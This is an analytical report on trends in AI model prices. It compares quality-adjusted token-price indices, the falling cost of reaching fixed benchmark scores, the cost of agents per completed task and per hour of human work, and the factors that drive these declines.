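Much the same thing happened in Zhu's data. Without the six anchors, the average capability of the models on sale rose by 1.55 standard deviations over the period, compared with 1.48 with them, but the median price gradient was 0.48 per standard deviation instead of 1.00. With all ten anchors, the gradient fell from 1.24 to 0.63 between the first window and the last, as if extra capability had become much cheaper, whereas without the six it rose from 0.27 to 0.49.

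The table gives the log rate under each treatment of uncertainty, with and without the suspect anchors. The calibration figures follow from the changes Zhu reports.

| Treatment of capability | All ten anchors | Without the six |
|---|---|---|
| Random draws (main estimate) | 0.51 (0.11 to 0.89) | 0.34 (−0.17 to 0.79) |
| Regression calibration | about 0.76 | about 0.36 |
| Best estimates treated as exact | 0.89 (0.59 to 1.19) | 0.38 (0.04 to 0.72) |

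Dropping the anchors cuts the rate by more than half in the last two rows and by a third in the first, where the interval around the change includes zero. The effect is smaller there because the random draws had already flattened the price gradient.

The estimates therefore run from 0.34 to 0.89, or from 29% to 59% a year. The three treatments agree closely without the six anchors, but this is not a good reason to favour a figure near 0.36, because those estimates link old and new models through only four tests, three of which have their own warning signs. Even the lowest estimate is nearly five times the matched-model rate, although only one of the three intervals without the six anchors excludes zero.

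### The OECD's index

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) has built a separate index. André, Bétin and colleagues (2025) report in *Developments in Artificial Intelligence markets* that it fell by an average of 80% in two years, a log rate of about 0.8 a year.

The OECD's *AIKoD data*, a note on methods, describes how the organisation gathers catalogue prices from the websites of companies that rent out AI models over the internet. The note covers 51 such companies in 11 countries. For text models, the formula is

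price = 0.75 × input price + 0.25 × output price × reasoning coefficient

The weights are the same three-to-one blend that Zhu uses. The coefficient is meant to account for reasoning tokens, which customers pay for but often don't see. The note defines it as final output tokens divided by all output tokens, including reasoning. For a model that writes 1,000 tokens of answer after 4,000 of reasoning, that would be 0.2, which would make its output look cheaper. The coefficient should instead raise the price, in this case by a factor of 5, so the ratio in the note is probably inverted. When several companies sell the same model, the OECD averages their prices.

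Quality is a weighted average of scores for four kinds of task: high-school questions, graduate-level questions, novel tasks, and answers that people compare and vote on. This is simpler than Zhu's approach because it doesn't require estimating the difficulty of each test, but the choice of weights determines how far apart the models' quality scores are. The scores are also still vulnerable to contamination, because they include MMLU and GPQA, and Zhu's audit flagged both MMLU and the Diamond section of GPQA.

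André and colleagues also track what they call the AI Economic Frontier, the set of models that offer the best performance available at their price in a given month. As in the threshold method, a model drops out if it is both worse and more expensive than a rival. Each month, cheaper and better models replaced about 30% of those on the frontier.

The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence markets*, a policy brief from June 2026, reports that the index for text models fell by nearly 80% between January 2024 and April 2026, a log rate of about 0.7 a year. Zhu's single regression for almost the same months, February 2024 to July 2026, gives 0.26, with an interval that ends at 0.62. The OECD's rate is somewhat above the top of that interval. Both rates are much slower than Epoch AI's estimates, the lowest of which is 2.2.

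### Dividing the price by a score

*Is Software Eating the World?*, a preliminary draft by Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues (2026), uses a shortcut instead of regressing price on quality. It divides the launch price of each of 21 leading models, released between March 2023 and March 2026, by the model's score on Epoch AI's capability index. It then fits a trend over time, giving less weight to six premium models and leaving out two others, including DeepSeek's very cheap R1. The adjusted price falls 38.5% a year, with an interval from 13.7% to 56.2%. The unadjusted price falls 24.5% a year, with an interval that includes zero.

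A fall of 38.5% is a log rate of 0.49, which is close to Zhu's 0.51 but probably isn't good support for it. Dividing by a score makes sense only if the score has a true zero, as weight and speed do, and Epoch AI's index has none. The index puts Claude 3.5 Sonnet at about 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so the calculation treats GPT-5 as 15% more product per token. If Epoch AI had subtracted 100 from every score, the two models would score 30 and 50, and GPT-5 would count as 67% more. A hedonic regression doesn't have this weakness, because adding a constant to every score or subtracting one leaves the price gradient unchanged.

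The adjustment is also puzzlingly large. Bontadini and colleagues report that scores rose by 8 points a year until about April 2024 and by 15 points a year afterwards. From a starting level near 120, that growth should add only about 0.09 to the annual log rate, but their two trends differ by 0.21.

### What customers actually buy

Statistical agencies weight prices by how much people spend on each product, so a price cut on a popular product counts for more. Zhu has no spending data for the main index, so a model that almost nobody uses counts as much as the most popular one.

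This could matter a great deal, because similar models sell at very different prices. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) used records from Microsoft's cloud service and from OpenRouter, a marketplace for access to models, and found that open-source models were 90% cheaper than closed models of the same measured intelligence. If a customer moves from a closed model at $10 to an equally good open one at $1, the customer's price has fallen by 90%, but Zhu's index doesn't move if neither seller changes its price. If the closed model is better in ways that benchmarks miss, part of that 90% reflects lower quality and shouldn't count as a price cut.

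Zhu had usage data for one check, covering 56 models in 2025. The quality-adjusted price of this group fell at a log rate of 1.94 a year (roughly 7-fold) when every listing counted equally, and 3.07 (roughly 22-fold) when each model was weighted by its share of tokens. The equal-weight figure is almost four times the main estimate, perhaps partly because 2025 was the year of steep decline and partly because these 56 models are a small and unusual group. Weighting by spending might give a slower fall than 3.07, because a dollar buys far more tokens from cheap models, so token shares give those models more influence than spending shares would.

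## How fast has the cost of a fixed benchmark score fallen?

Most studies that use the threshold method find that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls 5-fold to 20-fold a year, much faster than the main hedonic indices fall. For any one score, the cost drops steeply in the months after a model first reaches it and then more slowly, so the average rate depends on how long ago the chosen scores were first reached.

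### Early estimates from token prices

*Welcome to LLMflation* (Appenzeller, 2024), written for the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, gave one of the first estimates. It tracked the cheapest model each month that scored at least 42 on MMLU, an exam covering many academic subjects. In November 2021 only GPT-3 reached that score, at $60 per million tokens. Three years later Llama 3.2 3B, a small open-weight model from Meta, reached it for $0.06, so the price had fallen a thousandfold, or tenfold a year. For a score of 83, which GPT-4 was the first to reach in March 2023, the price fell about 62-fold in 20 months, or roughly twelvefold a year.

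The search covered only models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, so it may have missed cheaper ones. Appenzeller also warns that developers can train a model on MMLU questions, by accident or on purpose.

In March 2025, Ben Cottier and three colleagues at Epoch AI extended the method to six benchmarks and 21 score levels. Each level is the score of a well-known model, such as GPT-4's 33% on GPQA Diamond. For each level, they listed every later model that reached the score at a new lowest price per token, then fitted a line to the logarithms of those prices to get the annual rate. The slowest falls, about ninefold a year, were for matching GPT-3.5 Turbo on MMLU and on HumanEval, a test of writing short computer programs. The fastest, 900-fold a year, was for matching GPT-4o's score on GPQA Diamond. Epoch AI doubted that the fastest falls would last, because they had all happened in the most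 recent year.

These rates are sensitive to the choice of score, as the four levels on GPQA Diamond show. The last two columns are calculated from the dates and fitted prices in Epoch AI's data.

| Score to match | First price | Last price | Months between | Fall per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 33% (GPT-4) | $37.50 | $0.12 | 21 | 40-fold |
| 50% (GPT-4 Turbo) | $15.00 | $0.12 | 13 | 47-fold |
| 53% (GPT-4o) | $7.50 | $0.12 | 7 | 900-fold |
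| 56% (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) | $6.00 | $0.18 | 8 | 250-fold |

The price decline at the 53% level is nearly twenty times as fast as at the 50% level, even though the levels are only three points apart and both series end with the same model, Phi 4, at the same price. The 50% series starts six months earlier and includes a slow period, absent from the 53% series, in which the lowest price only halved, from $15 to $7.50.

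The end date also affects the rate, because each series stops at its most recent price cut and leaves out any later months without one. Epoch AI's data run to February 2025, when Phi 4 was still the cheapest model at 53%. Spreading the fitted fall for that level over the whole period to February lowers the rate from 900-fold to about 220-fold a year. That is still very fast, but most of the 900-fold figure comes from where the series starts and ends.

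### Pricing the whole test

*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2026) measures the cost of running a whole benchmark, because per-token rates overstate the saving when newer models write more tokens. It multiplies the number of tokens each model used in Epoch AI's tests, including reasoning tokens, by the lowest prices in archived copies of the Artificial Analysis website. The prices run from April 2024 to November 2025, with 138 prices for 93 models on GPQA Diamond.

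Their main estimates use only what might be called best-value models. They drop any model that scored worse and cost more than an earlier one, and then fit the regression

log(cost of running the benchmark) = β₀ + β₁ × logit(score) + β₂ × time + error

The coefficient β₂ gives the rate at which cost changes at a constant score. The method is close to a hedonic regression that measures quality with a single benchmark, but it leaves out models that a cost-conscious buyer would have no reason to choose. The table shows the factor by which cost fell each year, with 90% intervals. A factor below 1 means cost rose.

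| Benchmark | Best-value models | All models |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 5.3 (2.4 to 11.5) | 3.8 (2.1 to 6.8) |
| OTIS Mock AIME (mathematics) | 11.7 (5.3 to 25.9) | 7.0 (3.7 to 13.2) |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing faults in real software) | 4.7 (0.7 to 32.2) | 1.6 (0.4 to 6.9) |

Gundlach and colleagues summarise their main results as a 5-fold to 10-fold fall in cost per year. Their estimate for software rests on 13 data points, and its interval includes the possibility of no fall. They give three reasons why their rates are lower than Epoch AI's 2025 rates: they count the extra tokens that newer models use, they leave out the earliest years, and they have almost ten times as many models per benchmark.

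The rates are much lower when all models are included. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that many developers aim for other qualities, such as speed, which these benchmarks don't reward. The way they select models for the restricted sample also contributes to the gap. They compare each model only with earlier ones, so an expensive old model stays in the sample while an equally expensive new one with a lower score drops out. This tilts the fitted line downwards even if the typical new model is no cheaper.

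Threshold series have a similar bias. The lowest price yet offered for a score can never rise, and the more models companies release, the lower it is likely to go. Buyers benefit when one of many new models turns out to be a bargain, but typical prices may be falling more slowly than the lowest price.

The choice of which variable to predict pushes the estimates the other way. Gundlach and colleagues also ran a regression on the same best-value models that predicts the score from the date and the cost. On GPQA Diamond, the logit of the score rises by 0.68 a year at constant cost, and by 0.57 for every tenfold increase in cost. A buyer who is happy with last year's score could therefore cut spending by 0.68/0.57, or 1.2 factors of ten. That is about 16-fold a year, compared with 5.3-fold in the main regression. The same calculation gives about 29-fold for mathematics and 17-fold for software.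 (It reads the paper's logarithms as base ten, the only base that fits its other coefficients.)

If both scores and costs contain random error, the true rate probably lies between the two answers, which would make 5-fold to 10-fold a low estimate for these models.

Gundlach and colleagues also divided the models into bands by score. In the highest band on GPQA Diamond, the cost fell 31-fold a year, compared with 1.7-fold in the lowest. The cost in the 40% to 60% band dropped suddenly, so no line fitted it well. A single rate of 5.3-fold a year therefore averages over very different patterns of decline. The cost of running whichever model held the record rose over the same period.

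### Five benchmarks and a cost per question

The widely quoted estimate that the cost has fallen by 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year, comes from Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, a report for Epoch AI. It covers five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill, with data from 2023 onwards. For each benchmark, the report tracks the lowest cost of reaching a given score. Like Gundlach and colleagues, Roodman measures the cost of running a model on each question, so savings can come from cheaper tokens or from using fewer of them.

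The cheapest way to reach a score may involve changing settings as well as models. CatalystNeuro's August 2026 blog post *What Happens When the Cost of Intelligence Drops 100x* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna scores 33.9 at low reasoning effort, 47.0 at high and 50.1 at extra high on a broad capability index from Artificial Analysis. A buyer who needs only 33 would waste money on the higher settings.

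The rate of decline varies by subject. In their summary of the report, Roodman and Bye put it at 39% to 43% a quarter for games (7-fold to 10-fold a year) and 50% to 52% a quarter for mathematics (16-fold to 19-fold a year). Over two years, a 7-fold annual fall cuts the cost to about 1/50 of its starting level, and a 19-fold annual fall to about 1/360.

Roodman and Bye also write that the price has fallen 13-fold a year for five years, but the evidence from before 2023 is coarser. Appenzeller's estimate that prices fell a thousandfold between 2021 and 2024 is roughly consistent with that rate, although it is per token and uses one benchmark.

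The main example is a score of 75% on GPQA Diamond. An OpenAI reasoning model released in January 2025 could reach it for about $300 per thousand questions. Just under 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna reached it for 40 cents per thousand, a 725-fold fall.

The first model, which Roodman and Bye call o3, was probably o3-mini, a smaller model. They give its release date as 31 January 2025, which is when OpenAI released o3-mini. The full o3 didn't come out until April. Tabarrok's *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* (2026) and TechSpot's *The cost of AI performance is falling so fast* (2026) also call the model o3.

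Luna must have used very few tokens to reach a cost of $0.0004. At $10 per million output tokens, for example, $0.0004 would buy only 40 tokens. Even if Luna's tokens were several times cheaper, it could not have written out much reasoning. Much of the saving probably came from using less text to get the same score, which would not show up in a comparison of token prices.

The example is also far from typical. A 725-fold fall in 18 months is about 80-fold a year, six times the report's average of 13-fold. At the average rate, the cost would have fallen only about 45-fold in the same time.

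### Flat stretches and sudden drops

Some of these series don't fall by a steady percentage each quarter. On FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, the cost of a given score changed little between 2025 and 2026, then fell sharply in mid-2026, according to TechSpot. A forecaster who fitted a line to that series in spring 2026 would have found almost no decline, but would have found a steep one a few months later.

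Epoch AI's earlier data contain a similar case. GPT-4o scored 79% on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, in May 2024 at $7.50 per million tokens. Nine weeks later OpenAI released GPT-4o mini, which got the same score at $0.26, a 29-fold fall. Over the next five months, two more models only roughly halved the price, to $0.12.

Most of the fall in that series happened because one company chose to sell a small version of its own model. A drop like this depends on when somebody releases a suitable product, so it is hard to predict from the past rate. Averaging over several benchmarks and many score levels smooths out these steps, which is a good reason to trust the 13-fold average more than any single series. But for a buyer with one particular task, the price still falls in steps.

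### Costs fall fastest when a score is new

According to Roodman and Bye, the cost of a score falls by 66% a quarter when a model has just reached it and by 32% a quarter two years later. These rates are equivalent to 75-fold and 4.7-fold declines a year. They describe the later rate as half as fast, which is true of the quarterly percentages, but the natural log rate falls by almost two-thirds, from 4.3 to 1.5 a year.

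Suppose a task costs $100 when a model first becomes able to do it, and the log rate declines in a straight line between those two values. The task costs about $2.70 after one year and about 29 cents after two. Someone who expected the first year's fall to repeat would have predicted 7 cents, a quarter of the correct figure. The gap would keep growing in the third year unless the slowdown stopped.

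Roodman and Bye suggest that a company can briefly charge a premium for a new capability, until competitors catch up and better technology brings the cost down. The way researchers build these series probably adds to the pattern, because each series starts with the first model to reach a score. That model is often among the most expensive on sale, so almost any later model that reaches the same score will be cheaper.

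A price series for an old benchmark score can miss improvements in quality, because nobody sells a model that only just reaches that score. In Epoch AI's 2025 data, the cheapest model in October 2024 that at least matched GPT-3's 43.9% on MMLU scored 75%. Once every model on the market passes a threshold, the series follows the price of the cheapest model and shows no change if that model improves at the same price.

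Saturation, when the best models score close to full marks, makes this worse. A saturated benchmark has no room for harder thresholds, so a study that keeps using it will track older and older capabilities and tend to find slower falls. Researchers can add harder tests, but the average will then partly reflect how many new scores they add. The 47% a quarter is an average over one mix of old and new scores, and a different mix would give a different number.

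The gap between the score bands in Gundlach and colleagues' data fits the same pattern. The highest scores on GPQA Diamond were also the most recent, so it is impossible to tell from the bands alone whether the 31-fold rate reflects the difficulty of those scores, their recency or both.

Recent examples of very fast falls usually involve new capabilities. CatalystNeuro, a company that makes software for neuroscience, found that reaching one level on the Artificial Analysis index cost $1.22 per task in February 2026 and $0.022 in August, a 56-fold fall in under six months. The index combines nine tests, so the fall doesn't depend on a single test, and about a third of the weight is on tasks that take many steps. A decline of 66% a quarter would have reduced the cost less than ninefold in half a year.

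CatalystNeuro concludes that prices are falling faster than before and expects a 100-fold drop to take about a year. The acceleration may be real, but the same post estimates that the price of a given level of capability fell about 30-fold over the past year, which suggests that the 56-fold example is one of the steeper ones. If the decline for a given level slows over time, as it did in Roodman and Bye's data, the price in that example should fall less over the next six months.

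Price falls like these can still change which projects are worth doing. CatalystNeuro wanted to know how often scientists reuse published neuroscience datasets, which meant having a model read about 10,000 papers. In August this cost a little over $100, or about a cent per paper. At March prices, it would have cost several thousand dollars at the same level of capability, and the company would have settled for a sample of the papers.

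### Equal scores, unequal models

The threshold method treats two models with the same score as the same product, which can mislead. For example, Phi 4, the small Microsoft model that matched GPT-4o on GPQA Diamond, sets the final price in nine of Epoch AI's 21 series, all of them for science, mathematics or programming.

On the hardest competition problems in the data, Phi 4 scored 65% and GPT-4o 48%. But on MMLU, GPT-4o scored 87%, and Phi 4 scored below even the 86% that the original GPT-4 reached in March 2023. Phi 4 is also missing from the price series for models that match GPT-4 Turbo in Chatbot Arena, a voting site later renamed LMArena. Its price would have made it the cheapest model in that series, so it must have had a lower rating than GPT-4 Turbo or no rating.

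The price of matching GPT-4o depended on the test. In December 2024, when Phi 4 came out, the cheapest model that matched GPT-4o on GPQA Diamond cost $0.12 per million tokens, while the cheapest that matched it on MMLU cost $3.50, about 29 times as much. A customer who wanted a general assistant but relied on GPQA Diamond, a science test, would have overestimated how far the price had fallen.

This pattern doesn't prove that Microsoft trained Phi 4 on the test questions, because a small model built mainly for mathematics and science would show it too. Either explanation would affect the price series in much the same way. The threshold method always picks the cheapest model that passes, so it tends to pick models that are unusually good at the test for their size, and it is especially likely to pick a small model that was trained on the questions.

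Luck has a similar effect. Scores vary a little between runs, so when many cheap models are just below a threshold, one of them may pass by chance. Epoch AI reduces this effect by running many of its tests 8 to 16 times per model.

One remedy is to require a model to pass several different tests at once. Epoch AI's data can be used to do this roughly for GPT-4o. In February 2025, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash cost $0.18 per million tokens and beat GPT-4o on GPQA Diamond (62% against 53%), on MMLU (88% against 87%) and in Chatbot Arena (1,358 points against 1,285). The price of matching GPT-4o on all three had therefore fallen about 42-fold in less than nine months.

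Under the stricter standard, the fall came later, but less than two months after Phi 4's release, and the final price was slightly higher. In this case, the single science score was misleading about the date and the product but about right on the size of the fall. Three tests still leave out many abilities, such as handling very long documents, and a buyer who depends on one of them would need to test for it directly.

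## Is a completed task getting cheaper?

Some fixed tasks have become much cheaper to complete, but nobody has yet measured a reliable trend for completed work across the whole market. Benchmark prices leave out the time people spend checking results. Buyers also tend to give better models harder work, so their bills can rise while each task gets cheaper.

### Paying for failures and for checking

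*Cost-of-Pass* (Erol, El and colleagues, 2025) defines the cost-of-pass as the cost of one attempt divided by the probability that it succeeds, which is the cost per completed task without any checking. The paper calculates this separately for each problem and counts a human expert as one of the options, so a problem that no model can solve costs what the expert would charge rather than an infinite amount.

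As ten models came out between May 2024 and February 2025, the average cost of the cheapest option for each problem halved every 2.6 months on MATH-500 and every 7.1 months on AIME 2024, a harder mathematics competition. Over a full year, those rates would cut the cost about 25-fold and 3.2-fold. However, the fitted curve levels off at a constant, and the halving times describe only the part of the cost above that constant. On basic arithmetic and knowledge tests, the cost mostly dropped sharply with the first few models and then changed little.

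These are best-case costs. Picking the cheapest option for each problem assumes that the buyer knows in advance which models can solve it, and the formula assumes that recognising a correct answer costs nothing. It also treats attempts as independent. If a model always succeeds on half of a company's tasks and always fails on the other half, its average success rate is 50%, but paying for a second attempt never helps.

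Checking can easily cost more than the AI. Suppose an attempt costs $2 and succeeds half the time, and a person spends $20 worth of time checking every attempt. The cost per accepted result is

($2 + $20) / 0.5 = $44.

If the AI becomes ten times cheaper, the cost falls to ($0.20 + $20) / 0.5 = $40.40, a saving of 8%. Even if the AI were free, the cost would still be $40. A more reliable model would help much more: at the original $2 per attempt, a 90% success rate would reduce the cost to $24.44.

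But when a computer can check the work, for example by running software tests, the cost per accepted result falls almost in line with the cost of the AI. Most benchmarks are checked this way, which is one reason to expect benchmark prices to fall faster than the cost of ordinary office work.

Much of that work still needs a person to check it. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* page lists a November 2026 test of six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on tasks from the organisation's own work. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

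### Why agents use so many tokens

An agent is an AI system that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a file editor or a web browser. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) had agents built on eight models attempt each of the 500 software problems in SWE-bench Verified four times. On average, an attempt used about 1,200 times as many tokens as a conversation about code and 3,500 times as many as a single reasoning question.

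Most of these were input tokens, because the agent resends the whole history of the task to the model at every step. If each of 50 steps adds 2,000 tokens, the model reads 2,000 tokens at the first step and 100,000 at the last, for a total of 2.55 million. Doubling the number of steps roughly quadruples that total.

Caching makes this much cheaper. At Fable 5.2's standard input price of $8 per million tokens, reading 2.55 million tokens would cost $20.40. But only 100,000 of them are new, and Anthropic charges 20 cents per million for reading cached text. With perfect caching, the bill would be about $1.29, excluding any fee for storing the text. An estimate that ignores caching can therefore be far too high, even if it uses the correct list prices.

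The cost of a task is also hard to predict. Bai and colleagues found that the most expensive of four runs on the same problem typically cost about twice as much as the cheapest, and some runs used up to 30 times as many tokens as others. Spending more didn't reliably improve success rates, which rose a little from the cheapest run to the next and then levelled off. The expensive runs involved more repeated viewing and editing of the same files.

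Failed attempts tended to cost more than successful ones. The researchers compared 230 problems that every model solved with 100 that none did. GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 used up to half a million more tokens on the unsolved problems, and Kimi-K2 used about 2 million more. An estimate of the cost per completed task will therefore usually be too low if it assumes that failed attempts cost the same as successful ones. The models were also poor at predicting their own token use, and all of them underestimated it.

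### What agents cost in 2026

Running an agent on a long task now costs from a few dollars to nearly a hundred. In *Beyond Final Scores*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave seven models 36 tasks in AI research and engineering, such as speeding up a working but slow program. Each task had a time limit of 2 to 12 hours, and each model attempted it three times. A score from 0 to 1 measured how much the agent had improved on the starting version, relative to an expert's solution.

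| Model | Average cost per run | Average score | Average best score of three runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $89.90 | 0.739 | 0.790 |
| GLM-5.2 | $33.00 | 0.681 | 0.757 |
| GPT-5.5 | $16.50 | 0.663 | 0.772 |

DeepSeek-V4-Pro cost $4.30, while LongCat-2.0 cost $3.90 and scored 0.572 on average. The most expensive model cost 23 times as much as the cheapest. A buyer who ran GPT-5.5 three times and kept the best result would pay about $50 and get a slightly higher score, on average, than from a single $90 run of Opus 4.7. This only works if picking the best result costs little, as it did here because a program did the scoring.

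Li and colleagues priced all input tokens without cache discounts, so the real bills were probably much lower. *ShellBench* (2026), a test of agents on everyday tasks, applies cache discounts but leaves out grading, infrastructure and any unrecorded retries. Neither source measures what a customer would be charged for an acceptable result.

### A higher token price and three answers about tasks

List prices for the most capable models rose in 2026 and then partly fell back. OpenAI priced GPT-6 Astra at $10 and $50, two and a half times the $4 and $20 it charges for GPT-5.6 Sol. According to Forkast, Astra came out on 3 September at the same price as Anthropic's Fable 5.1, released a few days earlier. Their successors, GPT-6.2 Astra and Fable 5.2, both cost 20% less.

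Cheaper models have had larger price cuts. OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by 80%, to $0.20 for input and $1.20 for output, and the price of the mid-range GPT-5.6 Terra by 20%, to $2 and $12. GPT-6 Sol costs half as much as GPT-5.6 Sol. These cuts span too short a period to establish a rate of decline.

OpenAI argues that buyers should ignore token prices. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived* quotes co-founder Greg Brockman as saying that customers want "the price per task". OpenAI reports that Astra did better than its predecessor on software engineering and cost about 57% less per completed task. If that predecessor was GPT-5.6 Sol at its current price, Astra must have used about a sixth as many tokens per completed task.

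Tests by Artificial Analysis were less favourable. On its index of coding agents, as quoted by Simon Willison, Astra cost about the same as GPT-5.6 Sol and scored two points higher, with both at maximum effort. On its general tests, MindStudio reports, Astra cost roughly 75% more per task and used about 10% fewer output tokens. (Output tokens alone would make it about 125% more expensive, so the 75% presumably reflects savings elsewhere in the bill.)

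The same upgrade therefore made a task much cheaper, left its cost about the same, or made it much more expensive, depending on the tasks and the reasoning settings. A company deciding whether to switch would learn more from a trial on its own work than from any of these figures.

### Zhu's index of the price per task

Finding a trend for the whole market would require repeating that comparison across many models and months. Zhu tried this by multiplying each model's token price by the number of output tokens it uses on a fixed set of tests, then running the same hedonic regression as before. The three versions of the index differ even in the direction of the trend.

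| Version | Months covered | Annual change in logs | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| One regression for the whole period | Apr 2025–Jul 2026 | rise of 0.31 | fall of 0.61 to rise of 1.45 |
| 7-month window | Sep 2025–Jul 2026 | rise of 0.79 | fall of 0.16 to rise of 1.75 |
| 13-month window (planned in advance) | Mar 2026–Jul 2026 | fall of 0.48 | fall of 1.45 to rise of 0.62 |

All three intervals include zero. The last one runs from a 77% annual fall to an 86% annual rise, so it rules out very little.

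The main difficulty is that Artificial Analysis measured each model's token use only once, in July or August 2026. Zhu had to apply those counts to earlier months, so about two-thirds of the observations use a count measured later. If a provider's update made a model more concise in early 2026, the index would miss the saving. The index also leaves out input tokens, which make up most of an agent's use, so it reflects the cost of answering test questions better than the cost of agents' work.

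The first version of the paper, in September 2026, reported that the price of a completed task had stopped falling. It estimated a rise of 0.47 a year, with an interval from −0.45 to 1.39. Its stronger claim was that the price per task had risen by 0.98 a year relative to the price per token. But the interval for that estimate started at just 0.02, and the comparison covered only seven months. Over the 13-month window used for the main index, the price per task fell relative to the price per token.

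Zhu withdrew the claim in November because the data didn't establish it. The revised figures are compatible with either a steep fall or a steep rise in the price per task. They also can't be used to test Roodman's figure of a 13-fold annual fall in the cost of a fixed score, because they include only 14 of the 87 models that set the lowest costs in that study.

### The same task or a harder one?

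Much of the confusion about AI costs comes from comparing bills for different work. Suppose that last year an agent charged $4 for a task that takes a person an hour. This year it can do the same task for 40 cents, but its owner now gives it eight-hour tasks instead, at $10 each. The original task has become 90% cheaper, while the average bill per task has risen by 150%. The cost per hour of human work replaced has fallen from $4 to $1.25.

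The philosopher Toby Ord has argued that performance gained through longer reasoning has to be paid for at every use. Epoch AI replies that the cost of reaching any given level of capability falls quickly, so this expense may not last.

Benchmark costs allow a partly controlled comparison over time, because the questions stay the same while the answers improve. Gundlach and colleagues found that the average cost of running a model on SWE-bench Verified stayed roughly constant between April 2024 and November 2025, with a fitted increase of about 10% a year. For some models, a single run of the test cost thousands of dollars. The average cost of running GPQA Diamond rose. Over the same months, the cost of achieving a fixed score on these tests fell about 5-fold a year. Gundlach and colleagues attribute the difference to demand for better models, which are larger and spend longer reasoning.

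The cost per solved problem can fall even when the total bill does not. In a hypothetical example, one model costs $1,000 to run on 500 problems and solves 30% of them, or $6.67 per solved problem. A later model costs $1,100 and solves 70%, or $3.14 per solved problem. A laboratory with a fixed testing budget would notice the higher bill, but a company buying solutions would pay less than half as much for each one. The additional problems solved are probably harder, in which case this comparison understates the improvement.

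### The cost per hour of human work

One way to compare tasks of different lengths is to divide the AI's cost by the time the work would take a person. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures a model's 50% time horizon, which is the length, in human working time, of the tasks it completes with a 50% success rate. In 2025 METR published a chart showing how several models' horizons grew when more spending was allowed on each task. Dividing the spending per task by the horizon gives an hourly cost, which can be compared with about $120 an hour for a human software engineer.

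At their cheapest points on the chart, the models cost between 40 cents an hour (Grok 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) and $40 an hour (o3). Costs were much higher near a model's longest horizon. Grok 4 rose to $13 an hour, and o3 reached $350, well above the human rate. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour at a horizon of 45 minutes and $120 an hour at two hours. Models with longer horizons also tended to have higher hourly costs. If that pattern continued, the first models able to do very long tasks would do them at a price few businesses would pay.

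These figures have two problems. METR priced o3 and GPT-5, two of the most expensive models on the chart, at the higher token prices of the older o1. More seriously, the chart shows the maximum that a model was allowed to spend on each task, and most of the successful runs on short tasks cost far less than that.

Raising the spending limit mainly helps with tasks of four hours or more, and success on those raises the estimated horizon. At GPT-5's longest horizons, dividing the limit by the horizon in effect divides the price of a four-hour task by about 1.6 hours. GPT-5's successful runs on one- to two-hour tasks had a median cost of $1.29, but GPT-5 needed a limit of more than $10 to reach a horizon in that range. For the models on which the two methods can be compared, dividing the limit by the horizon gives an hourly cost 9 to 64 times the median for successful runs.

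METR's records of individual runs allow a better comparison. For each model, the token cost of successful runs on tasks close to its 50% horizon can be divided by what a person would be paid for the same task. The median ratio is about 3% for recent frontier models. The ratio has not trended upward across models, even though their horizons grew from minutes to hours. On this evidence, the cost of running agents rose mostly because the tasks got longer.

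The same records show how fast AI is progressing on a limited budget. The calculation finds the longest task that a model has at least an even chance of completing for less than a set fraction of the human cost. It fits one curve for the chance of success at each task length and another for the chance that a successful run stays within budget, then multiplies the two. Since 2024 the length of that task has doubled every 3.0 to 3.3 months, whether the limit is a quarter, an eighth or a thirty-second of the human cost, or there is no limit.

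The trend is more reliable than the 3% figure. Models probably succeed on the tasks that are cheap for them, which makes the ratio too low. Including failed runs raises it noticeably for o1-preview, o1 and o3, but barely changes it for most other models. Other errors may make the ratio too high. For example, METR's records don't separate input from output tokens, so the calculation uses the simple average of the two prices, which is too high if agents use mostly input. The ratio would have to be many times too low for the AI itself to cost as much as a person.

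The time a person spends checking the work matters more here, because METR's tasks don't need any. If a two-hour task costs $240 at the human rate, an attempt at 3% of that costs $7.20. If an engineer needs 15 minutes to check each attempt, which costs $30, and half of the attempts succeed, an accepted result costs ($7.20 + $30) / 0.5 = $74.40, or 31% of the human cost. Making the AI ten times cheaper would lower this only to $61.44, while cutting the check to five minutes would lower it to $34.40.

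## What makes AI prices fall?

Leaving aside the time people spend checking results, the price of a task done by AI is the product of four factors:

price per task = tokens × computation per token × cost of computation × markup

Suppose a task takes 10,000 tokens, each token takes 100 billion arithmetic operations, and a billion billion operations cost the provider $2. The task costs 0.2 cents to run, and a provider that charges three times its cost will bill 0.6 cents. The price is therefore the product of four factors: tokens per task, operations per token, cost per operation, and the ratio of price to cost. Halving any one of them halves the price, and halving all four cuts it to a sixteenth, so several moderate improvements at once can produce a steep fall. In logs, the four rates of decline add up.

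### What moves each factor

A model uses fewer tokens when its developer trains it to reason more briefly, or when a buyer finds that a lower effort setting gives the same answer. Lower token use is probably a major reason GPT-5.6 Luna costs so little to run on GPQA Diamond.

Computation per token depends mainly on the number of active parameters, the weights that a model uses to process each token. In an earlier version of their study that used prices from mid-2025, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues explain that both the arithmetic and the traffic between chip and memory grow in proportion to this number. Developers can reduce it by distillation, which means training a small model to imitate a larger one. They can also train a small model for much longer than usual, which raises the training cost but makes every later use cheaper.

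A mixture-of-experts model also reduces active parameters, by dividing much of the network into parts called experts and using only a few of them for each token. Du cites a DeepSeek model with 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active, so each token needs about an eighteenth of the arithmetic it would if all of them were active. Costs fall by less, because the provider still needs enough memory for all 671 billion.

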